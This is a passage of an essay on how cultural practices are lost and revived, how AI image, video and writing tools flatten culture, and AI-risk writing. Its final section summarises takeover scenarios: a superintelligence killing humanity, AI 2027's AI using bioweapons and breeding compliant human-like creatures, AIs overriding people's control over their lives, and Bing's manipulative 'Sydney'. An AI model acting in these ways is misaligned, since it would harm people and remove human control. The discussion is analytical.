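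Records can also become harder to use. The Ahom people of Assam, in north-east India, stopped speaking Tai Ahom in the late eighteenth century, but their priests went on reading Ahom manuscripts, and one compiled a dictionary in 1795. Yet when the priests helped with an English translation that appeared in 1837, they seem to have filled gaps in their knowledge with what one historian calls "spirited guesswork".

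### A navigator from Satawal

In the 1970s the Polynesian Voyaging Society, a Hawaiian group, built a double-hulled sailing canoe called Hōkūleʻa. It wanted to test the theory, then popular with some scholars, that Polynesians had drifted to their islands. A fair test required a navigator who used no instruments, and "there was no navigator from our culture left", as the society writes in *The Story of Hōkūleʻa*. So it turned to Mau Piailug, from the small Micronesian island of Satawal, thousands of kilometres to the west.

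Piailug guided the canoe out of Honolua Bay on Maui on 1 May 1976. It reached Mataiva, an atoll north of Tahiti, 31 days later, then sailed on to Tahiti, where more than 17,000people met it at Papeʻete. According to Maui Now, no voyaging canoe had sailed that route for about 600 years. The voyage proved that Polynesians could have sailed to Tahiti on purpose, though other evidence is needed to establish that they did.

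That voyage did not yet revive Hawaiian navigation, because the navigator was a visitor. In 1978 the society set out for Tahiti again without him. The canoe capsized within hours, and a crew member, the surfer Eddie Aikau, paddled off on his board to get help and was never found. Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian who had been studying the stars, eventually persuaded Piailug to break with custom and teach an outsider, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Legacy Continues*. In 1980 Thompson guided Hōkūleʻa to Tahiti and back.

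Piailug could teach what no archive contained, such as how to tell swells apart by the motion of the hull when clouds hide the stars. He taught much of this informally. Another Hawaiian, Shorty Bertelmann, began to learn in 1976 "from being with Mau", according to Kamehameha Schools, a Hawaiian educational trust.

He could not supply everything the Hawaiians needed, because his sailing directions were for the islands around Satawal, just north of the equator, and the route to Tahiti runs far into the southern hemisphere, where the sky is different. Thompson spent many hours in a Honolulu planetarium, where the lecturer Will Kyselka could show him the sky from any latitude. There Thompson worked out a star compass with Hawaiian names and a way to judge latitude from pairs of stars. The canoe was also new, with plywood and fibreglass in its hulls. The revival was therefore partly Micronesian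 and partly the Hawaiians' own invention.

Piailug, who died in 2010, initiated five Hawaiians as *pwo*, or master navigators, on Satawal on 18 March 2007. Thompson estimates that about 650 people have crewed Hōkūleʻa in fifty years, about 60 of them as navigators (Honolulu Magazine's *Hōkūle‘a’s 50th Anniversary*). In 2022 his students sailed to Tahiti, and for the first time a woman was both lead captain and lead navigator. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The storms at sea* (2025) reports that Thompson questioned his purpose after that voyage. His doubt, however hard for him, is good evidence that the practice had been passed on.

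At the end of 2025, Hōkūleʻa and a second canoe were in Auckland, and crews were training for further legs across the Pacific. The Maui News' *Hokulea celebrates 50th anniversary* (2026) reports that Thompson and two younger navigators visited Taiwan in 2026, ahead of a voyage planned for 2027, and spent time with the Tao people of Orchid Island, for whom the sea is still part of daily life.

Nobody needs a canoe to get to Tahiti any more. People now learn to navigate because they want to know what their ancestors knew, teach it to others and visit related peoples. Settlers and traders sailed for different reasons, but these purposes are still the sailors' own. The voyages also remain dangerous, as Aikau's death showed.

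### Rebuilding Ise

People rebuild Japan's shrine at Ise every twenty years, a practice Marshall Sahlins used to question Western ideas of authenticity. The regular rebuilding also avoids the need for a revival, because people keep the skill by repeating the work rather than trying to keep the original timbers, as a museum would. They also remake more than 1,500 treasures and garments each time. The most recent rebuilding was in 2013. The next is due in 2033, and priests held the first ceremonies for it in 2025.

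The shrine at Ise is rebuilt every twenty years, which is often enough for generations of builders to overlap. A carpenter can work on it as an apprentice in his twenties, take charge of part of the work in his forties and advise in his sixties. Nobody knows for certain why the interval is twenty years, so the overlap may be unintended. It lets apprentices watch experienced carpenters cut the joints and then cut joints themselves that have to hold up a roof.

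A skill that people remember but don't use tends to fade. *Use it or lose it* (2025) simulates Neanderthals who lit their campfires from wildfires. They lost the practice more often than they kept it, largely because they forgot how to do it between opportunities. The researchers conclude that keeping up a skill is at least as hard as inventing one. Carpenters at Ise would face the same problem if they stopped building for twenty years, but the complex includes more than a hundred smaller shrines that need work in the meantime.

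The method depends on money, cypress wood and peace. During the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, the cycle lapsed for so long that nobody who took part in the next full rebuilding had seen the previous one. Japan still had carpenters, however, and they presumably relied on records, on the temporary structures built during the lapse, and on what they knew from building other shrines.

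### How many learners does a skill need?

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) gives a mathematical reason to worry about groups as small as nine Wampanoag teachers or sixty navigators. In it, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tries to explain how a people could lose a useful skill while everyone was still trying to learn it.

Suppose the people in a group have different levels of skill at making nets, and each learner copies the best net-maker. Most learners end up less skilled than the person they copy. Henrich calls the most likely shortfall α, and it is large for skills that are hard to learn by watching. Learners' results also vary through luck, mistakes and experiments, and he calls this spread β. Because of it, a learner occasionally becomes better than the teacher, and the next generation can copy that person instead.

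A large group has more chances to produce such a learner. Under the bell-like curve that Henrich uses, which has a longer tail on the high side, the best of N people is on average β ln N above the group's mean. The average copy falls short of the best by α − βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. Subtracting the shortfall from the head start gives the change in the group's average skill from one generation to the next:

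Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The skill improves if the result is positive and decays if it is negative. Setting the result to zero gives the smallest group that can hold a skill steady, N = e^(α/β − ε). If α is seven times β, this is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. With β set to 1, a group of 1,000 would gain about 0.49 units of skill per generation, while a group of 400 would lose about 0.43.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to hold it steady |
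|---|---|
| 3 | about 11 |
| 5 | about 83 |
| 7 | about 616 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |

The number of people needed to sustain a skill rises steeply with its difficulty, so a shrinking group should lose its hardest skills first and may keep improving at the easy ones. Having a gifted individual reinvent a lost technique doesn't help much, because the next generation of copies will be worse again.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people on the mainland had hundreds more. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from soon afterwards. Meanwhile, the stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800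 to 1,000 learners for a given skill. By his formula, 800 people could maintain a skill with a ratio of 7, but a ratio of 8 would require almost 1,700.

He also cited a case of partial recovery. Islanders in the Banks group, in what is now Vanuatu, lost the ability to make canoes and went without them for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island had begun making them again, but the new canoes were crude and could not leave local waters.

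### Doubts about the model and about Tasmania

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues 2016) disputes both the assumptions and the evidence behind the link between population size and skill. It argues that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents, not from the best practitioner. If everybody copies a parent or the majority, the link disappears. It adds that a group can make up for losing its most gifted members by practising more.

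Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already accounted for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by p. This slows change but leaves the threshold at 616. The threshold vanishes only if nobody learns from anyone outside the family, which they consider unrealistic because foragers learn from great hunters and respected shamans. The reply answers the point about parents well but does not address practice.

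The Tasmanian evidence is weaker. Vaesen and colleagues write that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after Tasmanians stopped making the points, they still made bark canoes, woven baskets and shell necklaces, mined ochre, and taught their children many songs and dances. If so, they kept harder skills and dropped an easy one, which is the opposite of what Henrich's model predicts. Henrich and his colleagues left the Tasmanian case for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on it.

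Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. The critics counted eight studies that had compared population size with other explanations, such as a risky environment, and only two supported population size. One of the critics, Mark Collard, had found the predicted effect among 40 farming and herding peoples (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues 2013). Henrich's side objects that a census is the wrong measure, because members of a small band that often meets its neighbours can also learn from many people outside it.

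Experiments also disagree about whether larger groups hold on to complicated skills better. Several have found that they do, but in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distance improved over the generations only among those who saw the work of one, perhaps because the others had too much to take in.

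The model therefore explains how a small group *could* lose a difficult skill, but it is weak evidence that Tasmanians did. Nobody has measured α and β for Wôpanâak or for navigation, so 616 is only an illustration. Henrich's model also assumes that skill exists only in living people, but Wampanoag teachers can go back to the seventeenth-century documents in every generation, which stops some mistakes from accumulating. Hawaiian navigators have trained others across Polynesia, so the group they can learn from is larger than Hawaii's own. Both revivals would still be safer with more people, because with nine teachers, a few retirements could cause the kind of loss that the formula describes over centuries.

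### When a loss can be reversed

Vocabulary, grammar, measurements and the positions of stars can survive on paper for centuries even if nobody uses them. Timing, touch and judgement survive much less well. A reader can learn from a book that swells bend around an island, but not what that feels like at night in a moving hull. A skill that depends mostly on timing, touch and judgement can be revived only if someone who can demonstrate it is still alive.

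That person need not come from the same people. Hawaiians learned from a Micronesian, and the Wampanoag used related languages to work out sounds that their ancestors' spelling had left unclear. The builders who resumed work at Ise had other shrines to learn from. Revival from documents alone is therefore rarer than it looks, and reviving a practice is harder when no related one survives. The Ainu language has no known relatives outside its small family, and only a few people still partly speak the Hokkaido variety.

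A revival also needs people who regard the practice as theirs and have some use for it. The Tasmanians had such people, but Murasaki could find none for Sakhalin Ainu. Objects matter less. The Kwakwaka'wakw held a public potlatch 26 years before they recovered the first of their confiscated regalia, because they still had people who knew what to do.

Finally, they must be free to use what survives. In February 1953 Soviet censors banned the publication of any information about the Ainu, and officials removed photographs, field notes and census records from the archives. Researchers still cannot see them. Freedom also depends on money, since an apprentice who spends years learning Wôpanâak needs a salary.

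Even when all of this is in place, the practice people recover differs from the one that stopped, though they can carry it on. Kamehameha Schools' *Song Contest 2015 He Moku He Kanaka Program* (2015) warns that navigation could be lost again if the chain of teachers breaks even once. The fear is sensible, but Hawaii's chain had already broken once, and Hawaiians mended it with a teacher from Satawal. If young people on Satawal ever lost the skill, they could now learn it from Hawaiians, though they would probably learn Thompson's star compass too.

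## What do current AI systems reproduce of a culture, and what do they miss?

Hawaiian navigators had a living teacher, but image generators and chatbots learn about a culture almost entirely from records, mostly text and captioned photographs from the internet. These records probably have the bias that Regina Bendix described, since people photograph weddings more often than arguments over boundaries. The models should therefore be better at reproducing costumes than customs. Researchers have tested this fairly thoroughly, and it still holds for models released in 2026. Whether using these models weakens practices among people is a separate question. Answering it requires evidence of what people do over many years, and so far there is very little.

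### What people noticed in pictures of their own countries

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues at Google (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The participants wrote prompts about places and events they knew, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. Each judged the resulting images alone, then discussed them with others in a four-hour workshop. The researchers deliberately let the participants decide what counted as a good representation.

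Some complaints were about errors. Sri Lankans could not get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower, their country's tallest structure. An accuracy score can detect this error because the picture can be compared with the real tower. Such a score would not have detected most of the other complaints. Sri Lankans said the pictures lacked the post offices, railway stations and beaches that they see all the time. A Pakistani participant thought the long dresses in one image looked more Arab than Pakistani. Another complained that everyone in the pictures had a beard, and pointed to a man in the workshop who did not. Participants thought the beards recalled Western stereotypes of Pakistanis.

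The most telling complaints were about what people in the pictures were doing. One picture showed women at a press club wearing jewellery, as if at a picnic, but a participant explained that women go there to protest. Another showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, which an Indian participant said nobody would do. Each object in these scenes could be correct, but the activity doesn't suit the purpose of the place, which a viewer has to know from experience. Participants often found it hard to explain what was wrong and said only that an image had "a vibe".

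Qadri and colleagues use Gilbert Ryle's terms "thin" and "thick" to distinguish two ways of evaluating AI images of a culture. A thin evaluation compares what is visible with a reference, which is enough to judge an image of a tower. In a thick evaluation, people from the culture say what the image means to them and argue about it. The Pakistani group disagreed over whether AI images should show their streets cleaned up or include the stray cats and electricity poles. A participant from Kashmir said that adding women in hijabs might count as diversity elsewhere, but in Kashmir it only shows the majority.

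Thick evaluation is slow and does not give developers a number for comparing two models. A study of 37 people also cannot show how common each complaint is. The researchers accept much of this and want both kinds of evaluation. *I Recall the Past* (He, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to their case for asking insiders. In that study, 20 people made pictures of heritage sites with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and they overlooked more mistakes and biases when they did not know the site. An image of somebody else's culture may therefore look fine to most of the people who see it.

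### A street in Shanghai

Central Shanghai has a mixed style called Haipai, which grew out of more than a century of contact between Chinese and Western builders. In *From Remembering to Shaping*, Yang, Nah and colleagues (2026) asked nine pairs of people who had spent years in the city to build a Shanghai street in virtual reality. The participants described what they wanted, the image model FLUX.1-dev drew it, and a second model, Hunyuan3D, turned the drawing into an object they could move around.

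One participant, a student from Russia, asked for a building that combined Chinese and Western styles, with a street lamp casting warm yellow light. The image had lanterns, exaggerated upturned roof brackets and an overwhelming amount of red. She called it "too Western" and said it looked like a building from the underworld. She may have meant that it showed China as foreigners imagine it. Yang and colleagues call such results "Chinatown" aesthetics.

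The model could also render a brick wall without capturing the atmosphere participants remembered, such as the "oppressive yet warm" feel of a crowded lane. One pair produced that feeling themselves after generating a breakfast shop. The shop reminded one of them of the big steamer that used to stand at the entrance, and they added it. The street still felt too spacious, so he dragged the buildings closer together until his partner said it felt like the lanes she remembered.

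Part of the stereotyping was easy to fix. The researchers had trained an add-on for the image model on 312 pictures of local architecture. With the add-on, a request for "a red restaurant" produced a two-storey building in an old Shanghai style, which pleased a pair of participants who had been disappointed with the standard model. Participants used the add-on on request and were not assigned it at random, so the researchers could not measure how much it helped.

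The software also influenced what people set out to remember. One pair asked for a building with a cat-shaped neon sign on the roof and got only the sign. They liked it so much that they gave up on the building and began making other things in neon. Another pair found their narrow street oppressive to walk in, so they widened it and started planning a plaza. People also embellish their memories without AI, and the study had no comparison group that built a street without it, so the study does not show how much of the change the model caused.

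### Better models, similar stereotypes

Newer image models make fewer errors with objects. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), most images from five models failed criteria that drew on the views of the communities concerned. GPT-Image-1, the most recent model, produced the most acceptable images, but it still sometimes put invalid braille on the notetaking devices that blind people use and added decoration to the *mridangam*, a South Indian drum.

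Following instructions well does not prevent stereotyping. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) gave four image models neutral prompts and scored the results from 0 to 5, with higher scores meaning more stereotyped. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6 per cent of its images but had the highest stereotyping score, 3.49. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 3.16, though it returned no image for about a fifth of the prompts. Another AI model did the scoring, and many of the prompts concerned professions, race or religion rather than a culture's customs.

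Some stereotypes enter before the image model draws anything, because image services often rewrite a user's prompt to add detail. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) studied this step in DALL-E 3, GPT-Image and Imagen. In all three, the rewriting filled Finnish scenes with snow, pine and birch, even when the prompt was about advertising or politics. It added sombreros, mariachi and cactus to Mexican scenes. India was a partial exception, because the image models added bindis and curry without any rewriting, and the rewriting then added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. A company could presumably change its rewriting instructions quickly, but what the image model has learned is harder to change.

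Video is a better test of customs because it has to show people doing things in the right order. In *CultureVidBench*, Han, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven video models on 1,000 prompts covering 12 countries. The models generally rendered objects better than social practices and rituals. A video of an Ethiopian greeting, for example, has to show people touching shoulders in the proper way as well as wearing the right clothes. On a scale from 0 to 1, human judges gave the best model, Veo 3.1 Fast, 0.77 for showing the cultural elements in the prompt, and the best open-source model 0.49.

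An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave Veo 0.92 for the same thing. Other automatic measures are also unreliable. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) found that the usual scores for how well an image matches its prompt correlated poorly with human judgements of images of social activities. *CultureScore* (2026) reports that, for three video models, the standard quality measures were inversely related to cultural faithfulness. A developer who uses those measures to improve a model could therefore make its depictions of weddings more attractive but less accurate.

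### When AI suggests the next words

The evidence so far is about what models produce. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

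The researchers compared the texts by converting each one into a list of numbers and calculating how similar the lists were. The table gives the size of each change as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Texts compared | Increase in similarity when people used AI (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Indian texts with American texts, both groups using AI | 0.44 |
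| American texts with one another | 0.33 |
| Indian texts with one another | 0.26 |
| Indian texts with American texts, only the Indians using AI | 0.22 |
| Indian texts with American texts, only the Americans using AI | 0.12 |

Everyone's writing became more alike, and Indians' writing moved towards Americans' somewhat more than the reverse. The effects are modest. They are also less certain than the tiny p-values suggest, because the main test treated nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent observations, although the texts came from only 118 people and each one appeared in dozens of pairs.

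When people wrote emails without AI, a simple classifier could tell whether the writer was Indian or American 83 per cent of the time. When they wrote with AI suggestions, its accuracy fell to 60 per cent, close to the 55 per cent it would have scored by guessing "Indian" every time. The emails hardly mention festivals or food, so the suggestions must have changed more than the choice of topic. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the result either, since AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

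Indians who described Diwali without AI wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Those who used AI still chose Diwali, but tended to write about sweets, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe nearly any festival. None of the 24 Indians without AI named sushi as their favourite food, while it appeared in three essays by the 36 with AI, but these numbers are too small to mean much. Participants who were paid two dollars and wrote blandly about Diwali may also still celebrate it as they did before.

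A larger experiment with newer models found that the influence can run in either direction. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For each of the other two, they could edit an AI draft, one direct and the other full of apologies and polite hedges. The drafts came from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers counted indirect or apologetic expressions per 100 words.

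| Writers | Change with the direct draft | Change with the apologetic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

On average, at least 87 per cent of the words in the finished emails came from the draft. This partly explains the pattern, since a draft unlike the writer's usual style was bound to produce a large change. The researchers had also picked the drafts with the greatest contrast. The more informative finding is that people edited so little, though the emails were unlike their own style and addressed to a boss, albeit an imaginary one.

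Two details make the result less worrying. All three models wrote more indirect drafts when the researchers prompted them in Japanese, so a Japanese employee may usually get a less direct draft than the one in the experiment. People can also choose not to use the drafts. Sakai and colleagues analysed only those who had opened both drafts, which left out 36 per cent of the eligible Americans. One of the Americans who never opened a draft said writing from how they really felt was "more genuine".

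### Twelve songs from Mali

AI can also help people work with their own culture. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Musical Heritage and the Construction of Peace Narratives* (Coulibaly, Ly and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day workshop in Mali, where armed conflict has divided communities. Thirty people used ChatGPT and Gemini to write lyrics about reconciliation in Bambara, Fulfulde, Tamasheq and other languages, and used the music generator Suno to turn the lyrics into twelve songs.

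A prompt like "African music with drums" gave stereotyped results. Participants learned to specify a *kora* (a harp-lute) playing over a *balafon* (a xylophone), along with a tempo and a style of horn arrangement. They needed an average of eight to twelve attempts per song before they were satisfied. About 85 per cent of survey respondents thought the songs authentically reflected Malian musical heritage.

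Only 13 of the 30 participants answered it, however, and no control group made songs without AI. As Coulibaly and colleagues acknowledge, making music together for three days might have done people good even without the software. Ten participants represented ministries, and one song praises the alliance that Mali formed with Niger and Burkina Faso in 2023, so some of the project's aims were the government's.

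Participants had some control, since they chose the words and rejected what sounded wrong. But when they asked for the *imzad*, a one-stringed Tuareg fiddle, the software often produced an ordinary violin. Its filters also flagged the word "Niger", the name of the river that runs through the country. The workshop taught people to write prompts, which didn't require playing the kora, so a village that wants new kora players still needs someone to teach them. Five of the participants were students of traditional music, who may have gained a new use for what they knew.

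A local laboratory ran the Malian project on foreign companies' tools, but Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, built its own. In 2018 it ran a competition in which people read Māori sentences aloud, and it used the recordings to train speech-recognition software. It has refused to sell the recordings to outside companies and licenses them under a principle of guardianship. The software can transcribe old broadcasts of fluent speakers, which gives learners more to study. This is strong evidence that a community can control its own language technology, but whether more people will speak Māori as a result depends on the learners.

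Consulting experts is a weaker kind of control. In *Gen-Diaolou*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed an AI guide to the fortified towers built with emigrants' money around Kaiping in southern China, and consulted a heritage scholar, a museum director and twelve university students. A trial with 26 museum visitors suggested that the guide improved their knowledge of the towers. That is a good result for a museum, but it has little to do with whether people in the villages have a say in the guide.

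### Does using AI weaken a practice?

If AI were making people's culture more uniform, it might show first in what they write online, but two apparent signs of this disappeared once researchers corrected for text length. Liu had reported that conservatives' comments on one Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reanalysed the same six million comments and found that the measure of similarity had mostly tracked their length. Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, keeping nothing else about it, and still got 81 per cent of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. Answers on some technical sites in the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange also seemed to converge after ChatGPT, but they had only grown longer.

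The same check supported an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who had seen an AI's idea for a short story wrote stories that were more alike. It probably doesn't undermine the Indian and American results either, because those texts were all of similar length. So AI can make writing more alike when people use it for a set task, but this effect has not appeared across these two websites. Perhaps too few contributors used AI to change the average, or they used it differently from paid participants. In any case, little could be learned about a craft or a ritual from either website.

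Some craftspeople fear what AI will do to their work. In *LacAIDes* (2025), a Chinese lacquer artisan who tried an AI design tool said that artisans put much of themselves into designing patterns, and worried about what would be left for them to do if AI took that over. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Traditional Art Forms* (2025) mentions Guatemalan woodworkers and metalworkers who used image generators to find new motifs for bronze door knockers. Some of them feared that relying on AI would slowly erode their inherited skills. These artisans understand their crafts better than any outsider, but their fears are predictions, and in both projects people still made the objects by hand.

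*Technohybridism* (2026) points out that most experiments on AI and writing last a single session or use a limited sample. *Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a rare longer study, based on interviews with Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. Seventeen painters took part at the start, and 13 gave interviews in all five years. In 2021 one said AI felt like a toy. By 2022 many were calling its pictures garbage or soulless. Over the next two years they began to use it for backgrounds, references and rough drafts for clients. By 2025 some had settled on parts of the work they would always do themselves, while others described exhaustion, insecure employment or difficulty saying what was left for them.

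Digital painting is a recent commercial trade, and a study of 17 people with no comparison group cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a hard job market. Still, the interviews show how control can shift without anyone ordering it. The painters decided which tasks to hand over, but they did so under deadlines and client pressure they had not chosen.

The interviews also followed people who already knew how to paint. If AI harms transmission, it will affect beginners first, because in many trades they learn by doing the backgrounds and rough drafts that an experienced painter can now give to a machine. It took decades to be sure that Polish villages had stopped producing mazurka fiddlers, and these image generators have been in wide use for about four years. If the apprentices in a lacquer workshop had stopped designing patterns in 2023, the masters could still design them, so the workshop's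 bowls might look as good as ever.

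## Could a powerful AI preserve humanity in this way?

A lacquer master can stop using the design tool whenever he likes, and most people who use AI today could still manage without it. Some writers on AI risk worry about later systems that nobody could switch off or do without. People, or something of them, might then survive on terms they had not chosen. Most of these writers ask whether anyone would survive, and only a few also ask what the survivors' daily lives would be like. Those few rely on arguments and invented scenarios because no such AI exists to study.

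### People kept as relics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost every mental task) would probably kill everyone if a company built it with anything like present methods. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why they don't share the hope that a superintelligence would spare us out of curiosity. A chess program wins without a human champion's determination, and a superintelligence could likewise learn about the world without curiosity. If it did have a taste for interesting things, it could probably turn the matter in our bodies into something it found more interesting. If it wanted a record of its own history, it could have one without keeping anybody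 alive, perhaps by preserving brains "in amber" or storing a file of how people's atoms used to be arranged.

The history of museums supports the last point. A collector who wanted a record of a people could buy their masks, and the record didn't depend on whether the people kept dancing. Duncan Campbell Scott chose some potlatch pieces for himself while his department was trying to end the potlatch.

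Yudkowsky and Soares think even this outcome is unlikely, and "mostly expect artificial superintelligence to just kill us". The most plausible story they know of in which people go on living is not, in their view, a happy one. In it, an AI keeps records of people and eventually meets distant aliens, who buy a copy of the records and run the recorded people as software in a kind of zoo.

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in 2025, has a similar outcome in one of its two endings. An AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons in 2030, and robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies. The AI also breeds human-like creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit all day in something like an office, reading about what is going on and excitedly approving of it, because their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives.

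The four tests hardly apply to a stored brain scan, which does nothing. The office is a stranger case. Its creatures may be entirely sincere and may even enjoy the work, but presumably nothing happens if a report goes unread. The AI also gave them their reasons for working when it bred them, whereas performers for tourists have at least had their own reasons for taking the job.

### A wish to preserve people, distorted by other aims

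An AI might instead want people to live well, but also want a great many other things. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with a preference for "free people getting what they want", strong enough that the AI would devote a billionth of the universe's resources to it. That would still be several galaxies.

They doubt it partly because preferences interfere with one another. People who love nature would probably get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that eat their hosts alive if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve people would probably also want to change them, and nobody can say which of our habits it would want to remove.

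The phrase "free people getting what they want" could also describe very different outcomes. An AI could grant every wish, including someone's wish for the end of the world. It could let people grow and change but keep nudging them towards what it prefers. Or it could govern them for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, when AI training began in earnest. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions, because they don't expect a real superintelligence to do anything of this kind.

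Australian courts have already applied a rule rather like the one about the 2020s, when they held the Yorta Yorta to customs that a settler remembered from the 1840s. People governed by the values of the 2020s could still have their own purposes, teach their children and have plenty to lose, so many of their practices might pass three of the four tests. But those practices would fail the fourth test, control, whenever people wanted to change something that mattered. People might also wonder whose values these were, because people in the 2020s agreed about very little.

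An AI could freeze a way of life even if it meant well. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines memoirs by humans who serve ants. The humans try to do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts, as we hope a superintelligence would do for us. In one memoir, they have filled Mars with laboratories and are working out how to move the Earth to safety as the sun ages, all for the ants' sake. But the Ant Hill is "a sacred concept and not open to modification", so the ants stay on Earth in the same kind of hill for ever. Conitzer wonders whether they might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills.

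In the next memoir, the humans let the ants change, but somebody has to decide which changes the ants would want. The narrator is a lowly spaceship engineer who carries out the rulings of the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. The Council gave up talking to the ants about their preferences long ago, and has decided that some of them would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a right answer, because ants who could understand it would no longer be much like ants.

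In both the sacred Ant Hill and the Council, well-meaning keepers take control from the ants, either by leaving them no way to change or by making their changes for them. But the comparison assumes a very large gap between the AI and people. If an AI could explain its options to people, even with effort, it could ask them, and Conitzer accepts that people might then still have a useful say. The officials who listed *vimbuza* could have explained the listing to the healers in an afternoon, yet most of the healers had never heard of it.

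### When culture no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose their part in culture without any AI seizing power, even if each AI system did what its designers intended. It treats customs, stories and beliefs as variants that compete to be copied, somewhat as genes do. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts. A recipe or a method of settling quarrels spread partly because the people who used it did better, and a custom that badly damaged its hosts tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. This unplanned dependence on human hosts limited how harmful a culture could become.

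Kulveit and colleagues admit that the protection was far from perfect. It worked better for communities than for the people in them. Headhunting could last for generations although it killed people, and a village can humiliate a few of its members indefinitely without collapsing.

AI could remove even this loose limit, because it could eventually do everything people now do for culture. Printing changed how ideas travelled, but people still had to write the books, choose between them and read them. AI systems already write and recommend, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to communicate increasingly with one another. A song or a doctrine could then spread because AI systems handle it easily, whether or not it benefits people.

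Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models would then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it is only a partial example of culture without human hosts, because people who found it fascinating did most of the spreading.

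People might go along with such a change for good reasons. An AI companion has the endless patience that friends and relatives often lack, and AI-made songs and stories are cheap and can suit one person's taste. Once enough of social life runs through these systems, people who stay out are at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the legal system, which people can hardly use without a lawyer. The parents who stopped speaking the old language to their children were in much the same position.

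In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes more than ever but becomes marginal. They compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools and digital media have helped these peoples make more elaborate art, share knowledge more widely and build stronger ties with one another, yet they have relatively little influence in the states around them. In the more extreme outcome, culture changes too fast for people to follow, or harmful ideologies persist because they no longer depend on living believers.

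The Indigenous comparison describes something different from folklorization. A family that holds a potlatch, invites its own witnesses and decides what to give away has a living practice, however little influence it has in Ottawa. The four tests measure people's control over their own practices, and a community can pass all of them while others decide what happens to its rivers. Similarly, humanity could keep its practices alive and still be disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues write that the milder outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry about what comes afterwards, when people can no longer influence what happens.

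Work could become a display sooner than art does. In *AI 2027*, people realize in 2029 that they are obsolete. Many stop working and live on a generous basic income, while others, including leaders and managers, perform a "charade" of their jobs. A manager would still hold meetings, but the company would do no worse without her.

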